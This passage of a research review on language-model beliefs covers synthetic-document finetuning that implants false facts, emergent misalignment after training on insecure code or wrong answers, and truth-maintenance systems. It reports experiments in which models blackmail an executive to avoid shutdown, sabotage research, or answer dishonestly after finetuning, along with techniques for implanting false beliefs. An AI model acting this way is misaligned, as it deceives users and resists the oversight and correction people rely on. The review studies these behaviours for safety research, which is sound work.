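| Mathematics: the claim itself | 0.68 | +0.21 | 0.40 | +0.54 |
| Mathematics: downstream | 0.64 | +0.10 | 0.44 | +0.16 |
| Mathematics: negated | 0.59 | −0.22 | 0.54 | −0.26 |

Belief in the implanted claim rose every time. In the 3B model, belief in the downstream statements rose too, but training also disturbed unrelated statements more. The 8B model tended to isolate the implanted claim. It left unrelated statements mostly unchanged, but for two of the three claims it also barely updated related ones in the expected direction. With two models and 20 statements of each kind, these results only hint at an effect of model size. They also fit poorly with the results of Slocum and colleagues, whose much larger models used their implanted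 claims widely.

The scores are not coherent probabilities either. The scores for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. For the planet in the 8B model, both scores fell during training, so their sum dropped from 0.97 to 0.88.

The more worrying result concerns plain truths and falsehoods with no connection to the documents, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". For the 8B model:

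| Training text | Number of texts | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False baking advice | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False mathematics | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel bookings | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Helpful conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| OpenR1-Math, a set of mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

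Training on documents that asserted any of the three false claims narrowed the gap, while training on two ordinary datasets did not. Fitting a new probe after training gave the same result, so the old probe's outdated direction does not fully explain the loss.

The study's mathematics control casts doubt on its conclusion that exposure to false facts narrowed the gap. Training on OpenR1-Math, which is not a set of false claims, narrowed the gap by 0.13, nearly as much as the average of 0.15 for the false documents. The study attributes this to the change of subject matter, but synthetic documents about frozen butter are also unusual text. The gap also narrowed more as the number of false documents grew, so the table can't separate the effect of a more absurd claim from that of more training. A better control would be the same number of synthetic documents asserting something true.

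Training a model on opinions may have a similarly weaker effect on less related questions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal or conservative conversations and found that their views shifted less on questions further from the training topics, though the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias.

### Is Harry Potter real?

Synthetic documents often invent companies, people and places. A model trained on them should come to treat those as real, and should go on treating other invented things as fiction. Nutter and colleagues tested this by asking a model whether something was real or fictional, starting its answer with "It is", and comparing the probabilities of the next word:

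p(real) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

Nutter and colleagues first studied models from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden habits made for audit exercises. After Qwen3-14B read documents about its supposed habits, its average p(real) rose from 1 to 55 percent for Harry Potter and from 3 to 53 percent for the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*. Neither appears related to the habits. They call this reality drift.

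Some drift might be reasonable. A model that has just learned of several companies could infer that the next unfamiliar name is probably real too. That would make it reasonable to believe in Orrenhaus Labs, which the researchers made up, but not in Harry Potter.

They suspect that the timing of the training is to blame. Developers first train a "base" model to predict text, then give it further training, called post-training, to turn it into a useful assistant. Synthetic documents usually come after both. Nutter and colleagues instead trained on the base model, recorded the change in its weights, Δ, and added that change to the finished assistant:

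θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ

where θ stands for all of a model's weights. They call this grafting, and tried it on five false claims. In the table, "decisiveness" measures how consistently a model prefers one thing to another. It is 0 if every choice is a coin toss and 100 if the model always makes the same choice between any two things.

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the false claims | Gap between real and made-up things | Capability | Decisiveness |
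|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 9.8 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Documents after post-training | 92.8 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 30.6 |
| The same, stopped at about the graft's level of belief | 84.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 33.1 |
| Grafted | 81.8 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 60.1 |

The third row matters because a weaker belief might do less damage. At about the same level of belief, grafting still kept much more of the original model intact. The advantage was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights.

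To check whether the false documents cause the drift, the researchers put documents about one habit into an earlier stage of training and then did the post-training themselves. That model treated the invented things in its documents as real, but rated other made-up things as only 5 points more likely to be real than a comparison model did. Much of the drift therefore seems to come from training an assistant that was already finished, and a developer who can add the documents earlier may avoid most of it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the researchers' post-training was far smaller than a commercial developer's.

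A masked tag, like the one Slocum and colleagues use, also removed most of the drift, but the models then showed their trained habits less. Neither fix hides the training completely. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025) found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations enough to reveal the subject. Slocum and colleagues found that a model asked whether it had any surprising beliefs often named the implanted one, probably because the synthetic documents used words for surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. An audit team that knew this could succeed without any skill at auditing.

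### Training a model to believe its prompt

Another drawback of per-fact training is that every new claim needs a new model. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any claim placed between special tags in its prompt. They generated documents about thousands of false claims and put the relevant claim, in tags, before each document. The model learned to continue as if the tagged claim were true, and they then tested it on claims that were not in its training documents.

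An answer counted as belief only if it acted on the claim and neither the answer nor the model's reasoning cited the prompt, since a model that writes "according to the provided facts" is following instructions. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1.

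The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which made the task easier. On false statements from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training claims to about 0.6 with 4,000. The beliefs were also less firm than those from per-fact training, especially when users pushed back.

The gain was much smaller in a larger model. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 percent of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20 percent of the time. Sutradhar and Roger expect more capable models to be harder to convince because they have stronger prior beliefs and are better at noticing a conflict. The result is some evidence that capability protects against false beliefs, but it concerns claims a model can see in its prompt, whereas the models of Slocum and colleagues had no such source to cite.

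Sutradhar and Roger used Nutter and colleagues' real-or-fictional test to check for side effects. The original Qwen3-8B scored 0.938 for telling real things from newly invented ones, where 1 is perfect separation. Models trained on documents about a single claim averaged 0.620, and the prompt-trained model scored 0.842. The single-claim models still recognised real things, but gave invented ones an average 34 percent chance of being real, up from less than 1 percent.

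Part of the prompt-trained model's advantage may come from the tags, since the single-claim models had none and Nutter and colleagues found that a tag alone reduces drift. The prompt-trained model was also trained on ordinary conversations, including some with an irrelevant claim in the tags. With a low enough learning rate, training did not make it believe a claim once the tags were removed. This would be useful to an experimenter who wants the model to hold a belief for only one test.

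In a first trial, adding a tagged claim that the situation was real made little difference to the larger model's behavior. The model played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It chose blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without the claim and in 8 of 120 with it. The claim had little effect because the model rarely suspected a test even without it.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

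A probe can detect when a model asserts a claim but represents it as false, but passing a probe is weaker evidence that the model believes the claim. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted claims. Except for claims in the egregious class, the probe usually rated the false claim as true and the correct fact as false. But it did the same for models that had only been given a persuasive prompt, and those models often abandoned the claim under pressure.

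Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder by implanting 20 false and 20 true claims in a single 8B model and including such claims in the training data of what they call an adversarial probe. They tested the probe on a subject it had not been trained on. It caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before.

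Detection by the adversarial probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The probe relied partly on features for hypothetical situations, which suggests something short of full belief, but also on features for how normal a text seems, which might only reflect the synthetic documents' odd style. The model may also disbelieve a claim that such a probe misses, since the probe looks for one direction in the activations of one layer, and the model could represent doubt in some other form.

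Probes and other measures can differ on what training changed. Judged by word probabilities, the main change in Nutter and colleagues' models was that they came to treat made-up things as real. Judged by truth probes, the main change was that real things looked less real, falling from 76 to 60 percent in Qwen3-14B, while made-up ones rose only from 45 to 50. Both measures show the two groups moving closer together, but word probabilities suggest that the models became too ready to accept made-up things, while the probes suggest that they became less able to recognize real ones.

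Sutradhar and Roger also used the Jacobian lens, which translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely. They counted how many of the top ten words at each point meant something like "false" or "mistaken". At the end of a tagged false claim, the original model averaged 0.53 such words and the prompt-trained model 0.01, the same as for a true claim. This looks like belief, but training also cut the count from 1.74 to about 0.3 for false statements outside the tags, which it was not supposed to make the model believe. The signal may therefore have weakened in general.

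Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model best defended the claims with the fewest such words. They found no relation in the prompt-trained model and a moderate one after further training that rewarded the model for not citing the prompt. But this further training could also have taught the model not to mention a claim's source without making it believe the claim any more firmly. Audits would most need claims about the model's own situation, but for these Sutradhar and Roger measured only the model's behavior and do not claim that it believed them.

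## Experiments on conduct: training a model to say what it does not believe

Training on synthetic documents can make a model represent a false claim as true, whereas other kinds of training make a model state a claim that it still represents as false. These other kinds hardly change the model's beliefs, but they are not necessarily safer. In recent experiments, models trained to contradict their own beliefs also began to give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to the training.

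### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. As *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the security holes alone can't have caused it.

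Researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and a professed love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Most still measure it in the original way, with a second language model rating each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that the resulting rate depends on the judge, the cut-offs and a small set of questions, and that it may not distinguish a damaged model from a malicious one. They built a benchmark of 3,202 items on eight kinds of misconduct, including deception, discrimination and hostility to humans, and ran it on eight models and 13 training sets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. Training on good answers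 to the same prompts produced almost no misalignment.

So the effect is real but less uniform than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes it as brittle. In those experiments, a difference in answer length accounted for most of the almost immediate recovery that a misaligned model seemed at first to make after a few good examples.

The misbehaviour also tends to be worse on prompts that are closer to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each test prompt lay from the training data in the original model's activations. This distance and the harmfulness of the finetuned model's answers had an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for instance by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the effect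 by about half.

### Five levels of wrongness

Developers rarely finetune a model on openly harmful text, so it is unclear how often any of this would happen in practice. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested false but harmless answers, which are more likely to appear in finetuning data.

The researchers took questions about arithmetic, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, and instructed a model to answer each with one plausible mistake, stated confidently. The model then rewrote each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini scored every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the versions into five levels. They deleted the instructions before training, so the training data contained only the questions and confident wrong answers.

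The table shows answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The correct answer to the arithmetic problem is 108, which is 90 percent of the maximum reward of 120 (half of 240).

| Level | Arithmetic | Where is the Eiffel Tower? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets up 120 × 0.90 correctly, then answers 110 | Madrid |
| 3 | Takes the maximum to be 360 and answers 324 | London |
| 5 | Turns 90 percent of 120 into half of 480 and answers 240 | Floating in the Gulf of Mexico |

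The levels reflect both how badly the reasoning fails and how far off the answer is, so in this example the level 5 answer is closer to the truth than the level 3 answer.

The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level of each subject, and on correct answers for comparison. In all four subjects, the more strongly the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned the finetuned copy became. In mathematics, for example, misaligned answers rose from 4 to over 60 percent. The correlation between disbelief and misalignment was above 0.8 on Betley's questions and above 0.7 on a second set from the UK's AI Security Institute.

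The trained models were internally inconsistent, since they wrote wrong answers but still gave the true answer the highest probability in multiple-choice questions. Each question offered the true answer and one wrong answer from each level, and the researchers rotated the six options so that position couldn't explain the preference. Before training, the truth probe separated true answers from absurd ones more easily than from subtly wrong ones, but after training the subtly wrong ones were easier to separate.

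The models' activations also shifted along persona vectors, which are directions in the activations associated with particular traits. Researchers can find a persona vector by comparing a model's activations when it is told to be, say, evil with its activations when it is told to be kind. On neutral questions, the finetuned models shifted most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and shifted further at higher levels of wrongness.

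### One false fact at a time

A developer who updates a model is more likely to change a few facts than thousands of arithmetic answers. In a second experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact per model. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model firmly believed, including Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Germany's legalisation of cannabis.

For each fact they wrote 120 questions that didn't presuppose either version of events. One user wants an explainer about the Brexit referendum for a school newsletter. Another lives in London and wants help planning a weekend in Paris, including anything to sort out before travelling. The model answered these questions under one of three kinds of instruction:

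- **True:** the prompt described what happened and told the model that it knew this with complete confidence.
- **Instructed false:** the prompt told the model that it answers questions about this topic incorrectly, always on the basis that Remain won, and never admits that this is false.
- **Immersive false:** the prompt described a world in which Remain won, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

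The researchers again deleted both the bare instruction and the coherent story before finetuning. The model was trained only on the answers that each prompt had produced.

Every model trained on false answers went on to assert its false fact. To find out whether the model had also stopped believing the true one, the researchers ran a truth probe on statements about the fact and computed

B = (T − F) / s

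where T is the average score of the true statements, F is the average score of the implanted false ones, and s is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated prompts. If the true statements average 4, the false ones 1, and unrelated scores have a standard deviation of 2, then B is 1.5. They call this number the surviving belief in the true fact. When it is well above zero the truth still outranks the implanted claim, and below zero the claim has taken over.

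Among models trained on the instructed answers, those with more surviving belief were more misaligned. The correlation across facts was 0.96 on Betley's questions and 0.77 on the AI Security Institute's. For models trained on the immersive answers, it was 0.80. Most of these models had surviving-belief scores below zero, meaning they had come to believe the false fact, and they were also less misaligned. Immersive training produced less misalignment than instructed training for all 12 facts on Betley's questions and for 11 on the Institute's, where the two tied on a fact about mitochondria. The difference was large for Pluto, mitochondria and the largest ocean, and almost zero for some political news and Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize.

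The model trained on a false claim about Pluto was also the one exception to the main pattern. It was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted, and the correlations of 0.96 and 0.80 exclude it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible explanation is the way B is measured. B falls when the true statements start to look false, but it also falls when the false statements start to look true while the true ones stay as they were. In the second case the model represents both as true, much like a glut, and B is near zero although the old belief is intact. Reporting T and F separately would show whether this happened with Pluto.

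Loss of general ability probably doesn't explain the misalignment, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. For the two facts the researchers checked, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about a point of the original model's. But those scores came from the probabilities the models gave to answer letters, and the researchers' first experiment showed that these probabilities can still favor the correct letter after a model's written answers have become wrong. The models trained on false answers also scored five to eight points below those trained on true ones on a test of following written instructions.

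### What a filter can see

Automated safety checks found little that was dangerous in these datasets. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged at most 2.25 percent of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25 percent. The same tools flagged between 76 and 99 percent of openly bad medical and financial advice. Neither tool distinguished the instructed answers from the immersive ones. Llama Guard isn't very discerning, since it also flagged nearly half of a set of prudent financial advice, apparently because of the topic.

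A simple classifier that counts words told the two datasets apart 89 percent of the time. When the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on a seventh, its accuracy was only 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It had learned wording specific to each fact, which does not help screen a new update.

Persona vectors did slightly better. Both false datasets showed more hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness than their true counterparts, by similar amounts, so these traits can be used to detect false data but not to predict how much harm it will do. But the instructed answers scored reliably higher on sycophancy for each of the seven facts tested. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suspect this is because their prompt required compliance.

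### Competing explanations

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the inconsistency itself causes the misalignment, and that a model behaves worse in general when it keeps asserting what it represents as false. The comparison between instructed and immersive answers supports this, because the models that came to believe the claim misbehaved less.

Some of their results fit the explanation badly, however. At the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly in models trained on immersive answers, so these models must differ from the others in something besides inconsistency. The mismatch between measures also differed between the two experiments. With single facts, the models misbehaved most when the probe still separated truth from falsehood, but across the five levels of wrongness, they misbehaved most when it separated them least.

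Perhaps training on thousands of varied falsehoods disrupts how a model represents truth in general, while training on one false fact does not. Sturgeon and colleagues found such a disruption in a Llama 3.3 70B model with emergent misalignment. The direction in its activations that best separated true from false statements had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the corresponding direction in the original model, where 1 would mean no change.

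A rival explanation is that the wrong answers teach the model to write as a dishonest character. Language models learn to predict text by every sort of author, and a plausible author of confident answers that contradict what the model has learned is a liar, who may well behave badly in other ways. On this account, the model's disbelief matters only as evidence about the author. This would explain why misalignment rises as the answers become more wrong, and why training on insecure code caused little misalignment when the code was for a security course. It could also explain the difference between the two false datasets, because the model that wrote the instructed answers had been told to answer incorrectly and conceal it, and traces of that may remain in the wording.

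Experiments on activations give this account some causal support. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions, present in the model before finetuning, that underlie the broad misalignment. Removing them from the activations during finetuning prevented the misalignment, and adding them to a model that had not been finetuned produced it. Repeating these experiments on the models of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues would show whether training on harmless false facts acts through the same directions.

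Dishonesty is probably only part of such a character. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent and made it less honest. Steering its activations towards honesty made it more honest than it was before the training, but 20.8 to 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned.

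Sturgeon and colleagues' results also count against the idea that the misaligned model is playing a character that simply lies. In their misaligned Llama model, false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 0.28 of the way from "false" to "true" on the probe, compared with 0.05 for the beliefs of historical figures in models trained to play them. The misaligned model stood by false claims 56 percent of the time when challenged, and reasoned from them 82 percent of the time. This looks more like a character with different convictions than one that hides what it knows. The results are also a problem for the inconsistency account, because a model that partly believes its misaligned claims contradicts itself less.

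Li and colleagues reject the character account altogether. They found that a model prompted to be evil is about equally evil however close a question is to the training data, whereas a finetuned model is worst on questions close to that data. They also extracted a "misalignment direction" from a model trained on insecure code. Removing it from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned. These results rule out a complete switch to a single evil character that appears in every context, but they may not rule out a character that the model adopts more readily in some contexts than others.

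The third account starts from the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. Many changes to the weights would reproduce the wrong answers, including some that affect only arithmetic. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite an argument by Anna Soligo and colleagues that training finds the broad change because it is easier to learn than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The optimizer account predicts this result, although an undiscovered narrow solution could still exist. The account explains why a change is broad, but it doesn't by itself predict that one set of false answers about Brexit will do more damage than another.

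### An experiment that would separate them

In the existing data, disbelief and apparent dishonesty rise together. An experiment would have to vary them separately.

Take one false claim, for example that an opioid sold by the clinic is not an opioid. Train one copy of a model on synthetic documents until it believes the claim, and train another copy on as many documents that state the truth. Then finetune both copies on answers that assert the claim, in two versions. In the sincere version, the text shows that the author believes it, as a doctor with an outdated manual might. In the deceitful version, the author plainly knows better. The accounts predict different results:

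- If inconsistency is the cause, the copy that disbelieves the claim should become misaligned with either version, and the copy that believes it with neither.
- If the model learns a dishonest character, the deceitful version should misalign both copies. The sincere version should do little harm, even to the copy that disbelieves it.
- If the optimizer account is right, misalignment should follow how hard each lesson is to learn narrowly. Researchers could estimate this by penalising any change in the model's answers to unrelated questions and measuring how much longer the training takes.

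The researchers would need to check with a probe that the sincere answers hadn't changed the disbelieving copy's belief. The instructed and immersive datasets come close to this design, but they change both the model's belief and how honest the author appears. Domingues and colleagues note a similar problem across the field: each explanation is based on its own mix of data, models and training methods, so nobody can test one against another.

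### Good behaviour that stays narrow

Developers would like good behaviour to spread from a few examples as easily as bad behaviour seems to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to achieve this after Claude 4 models did badly on tests of "agentic misalignment". These tests put an AI agent in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal or avoid shutdown by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

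The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4, with the amount of training text in tokens (word pieces).

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 percent |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15 percent |
| The same, with answers that discuss the AI's values | About 30 million | About 3 percent |
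| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1 percent |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1 percent |

Training on tens of millions of tokens of correct behaviour alone barely helped, even though the situations were very like the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped a great deal. Training on advice was the most efficient by far, although in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. It also produced the best behaviour on a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered too. Misaligned behaviour stayed at 19 percent without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why).

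Training a model on dilemmas close to those in a test can also hide the problem from a developer who looks only at that test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train on such dilemmas, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the blackmail tests. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Kutasov and colleagues think that their earlier safety training, mostly on ordinary chats, did not carry over to situations where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what ordinary text, including science fiction, had taught it about how AIs behave. In one test it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. But models gave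 different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, so the training had not fully made the new values part of how the model describes itself.

Earlier training can also determine what a model learns from later training. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) first trained models on documents about a "Model Spec", a developer's description of how a model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents described.

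Anthropic has not solved the problem. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Bad behaviour appears to spread and good behaviour appears not to, partly because of what researchers expected or wanted. Betley and colleagues expected no misaligned answers to their 48 questions, so 6 percent was alarming. Anthropic wanted none in its tests, so a fall from 22 to 15 percent was disappointing. But the character account suggests there is also a real difference. Almost any character might decline to blackmail someone in a test, including one that has merely learned to recognise such tests, but fewer would confidently tell a user that the Eiffel Tower is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. On this account, explaining the reasons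 for good behaviour would help because it narrows the range of characters the AI could have.

### Updating what a model knows

Suppose a regulator reclassifies the clinic's drug, and the developer of the clinic's chatbot finetunes it on a few hundred questions and answers that give the new class. The chatbot then answers correctly and would pass a test of recall. If it still represents the drug as belonging to the old class, the update has stayed isolated. The chatbot might then give inconsistent advice about the drug, and the single-fact experiment suggests that it could also behave worse on other subjects.

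To a model, a true update that contradicts what it learned looks the same as a falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues therefore recommend checking both whether an updated model can state the new fact and whether it believes it. A developer could use a truth probe before and after training. The first check, of the old belief, could also identify the updates most likely to cause trouble.

The form of the training data probably matters too. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned the facts in the constitution better from documents than from chats with the same content. They suggest that when a model reads unfamiliar claims in an assistant's answers, it may learn that the assistant makes things up. Synthetic documents that explain why the regulator changed its mind, and what follows for labels and prescriptions, would give the chatbot facts it could believe. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues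 have not tested this, nor did they study targeted weight edits. They trained all their models on questions and answers using LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to the weights.

Many routine updates may carry little of this risk. The researchers dropped some facts because the original model did not believe the true version, and all of these were events after its training data ended. Such news often contradicts nothing the model believes, and nobody has yet measured whether training on it causes misalignment. Updates that overturn something the model firmly believes, such as the class of a well-known drug, are more worrying.

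Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixing harmless data into the training, or adding harmless training afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests but left it in place on prompts that resembled the original training data. Developers therefore also need to test conduct on prompts of that kind. For the clinic's chatbot, that means testing how it responds to patients who ask about the reclassified drug, as well as asking it general questions such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

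## Built systems: checking a model's contradictions from outside

A developer can also leave the clinic's chatbot as it is and put a checking program around it. The program prompts the model for its judgments and stores each one as a separate statement. The program can then handle conflicts among these statements itself, using belief revision or a paraconsistent logic.

### Finding the cheapest repair

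Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, took the revision approach with a system called REFLEX. In one of their examples, a model answered "yes" when asked whether giraffes give live birth and also when asked whether spiders do, and it was more confident about the spiders. REFLEX works backwards from each possible answer:

1. It prompts the model for reasons that would make the answer true, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal".
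2. It asks the model whether each reason is true and whether the reasons together imply the answer, and records the model's confidence each time.
3. It does the same for the reasons themselves, up to five levels deep, and adds the negation of every statement.
4. It passes the resulting graph to a weighted MaxSAT solver, a program that finds the true-or-false labels with the lowest total cost.

Changing a label costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking a rule costs as much as the model's confidence in the rule. Suppose a model makes these judgments about the clinic's drug:

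- "The drug is an opioid" is true (confidence 0.9).
- "Opioids of this kind are addictive" is true (0.8).
- "The drug is addictive" is false (0.6).
- The first two statements together imply the third (0.95).

These judgments conflict, and there are four simple ways out:

| Repair | Cost |
|---|---|
| Break the rule and keep all the labels | 0.95 |
| Decide that the drug is not an opioid | 0.9 |
| Decide that such opioids are not all addictive | 0.8 |
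| Decide that the drug is addictive | 0.6 |

Changing two labels would carry a penalty of at least 1.4, so the solver labels the drug as addictive. Confidence serves the same function here as entrenchment in belief revision. If the model's confidence that the drug was not addictive had been 0.85, the solver would have rejected the general claim about opioids instead.

The repair therefore depends on how the system converts the model's scores into penalties. Raw scores cluster near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues rescale each statement's score c to e^(9(c − 1)). This turns 0.99 into 0.91 but 0.9 into 0.41.

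The tests of REFLEX used three sets of multiple-choice science questions and a model with 11 billion weights. Consistency here is the share of rules whose conclusion the system believes, among the rules whose premises it believes.

| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0 percent | 96.1 percent | 79.4 percent | 79.9 percent |
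| OBQA | 88.2 percent | 95.9 percent | 74.0 percent | 75.0 percent |
| QuaRTz | 85.7 percent | 96.6 percent | 80.2 percent | 80.0 percent |

The beliefs became more consistent, but their accuracy hardly changed. The gain in consistency was almost guaranteed, because the solver minimises violations of the same rules used to calculate the consistency score.

Some repairs introduced errors. One model correctly answered that river deltas could not always provide fresh water. But it also answered, with high confidence, that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs could always provide fresh water, so the solver restored consistency by reversing the correct answer.

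### Sets of related answers

A newer system uses a solver to check a series of answers about one case. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access rules, each with several related questions. The model answers each question "entailed", "contradicted" or "unknown". After each answer, the solver checks whether all the answers so far can be true together with the case file. If not, it picks out a small group of answers that conflict, and the model proposes a repair.

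For DeepSeek-R1, the share of question sets with jointly consistent answers rose from 56 to 94 percent, and accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. The process took 1.55 times as long as answering directly. Taking a majority vote over 20 attempts at each question took 2.75 times as long and was slightly more accurate, at 86 percent, but left only 63 percent of the sets consistent, because voting doesn't compare answers to different questions.

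Salla and colleagues prefer repairs that withdraw as few earlier answers as possible. Taken literally, this rule always keeps the earlier answer, because changing the latest one to "unknown" is enough to remove the conflict. It reverses AGM's success postulate, under which new information is always accepted, and is no better at finding the truth. In their own example, though, the system corrects the earlier answer.

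Finding the smallest repair can take exponential time, but *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that it is feasible when conflicts stay local. The time grows as 2^(t+1), multiplied by a polynomial in the number of claims and conflicts, where t measures how interconnected the conflicts are. The clinic's notes have one conflict among three claims, so t = 2 and the exponential factor is 8, however many unrelated notes the clinic adds. With t = 30, the factor is about two billion.

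### Recording what depends on what

Programs that track the reasons for their beliefs are much older than language models. *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records a justification for each belief. *Truth Maintenance* (McAllester, 1990) describes Doyle's system as an independent module that maintained beliefs for general problem-solving programs. REFLEX plays a similar role for a language model.

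Suppose such a system has concluded that the clinic's drug is addictive because it is an opioid, and that it belongs in the locked cabinet because it is addictive. If someone withdraws "it is an opioid", the system follows the records and withdraws both conclusions, unless another justification supports them. It keeps its belief about the clinic's opening hours, since no record connects that belief to the drug. When two conclusions conflict, the system traces them back to the assumptions responsible and reconsiders only those, a method Doyle called dependency-directed backtracking.

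Language models seem to need this kind of help. *NAQD Env* (2026) tested whether three models acting as agents would withdraw the work that depended on a failed premise and carry on with the rest. Across 350 scenarios and three prompts, the models withdrew at most 6 percent of what they should have. Only one of 3,150 runs fully matched the reference solution.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, built a truth maintenance system for an agent's long-term memory. If a user moves from Sydney to San Francisco, the system marks the old address as superseded and the restaurant tips based on it as doubtful. It made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best competing system made 29. Most of this advantage came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. When the system no longer passed changes on to dependent memories, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which could be chance.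 Wang and colleagues also supplied the links between memories by hand, and they say that finding such links in ordinary text is an unsolved problem.

A language model can itself write the links that record which claims depend on which. In *Grounded Continuation* (2026), a model translates each turn of a conversation into operations such as adding or withdrawing a claim. A separate program then finds everything that depended on a withdrawn claim without calling the model again, in time proportional to the number of arguments and links. Errors in the model's translation can make the program's result wrong.

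In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) measured how far we can trust a model's own record of its reasons. Claude Sonnet built a database from 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from papers later retracted. For each item in the database, the model listed the evidence that would be enough to support it. Choudhary then removed the retracted evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion from the remaining evidence.

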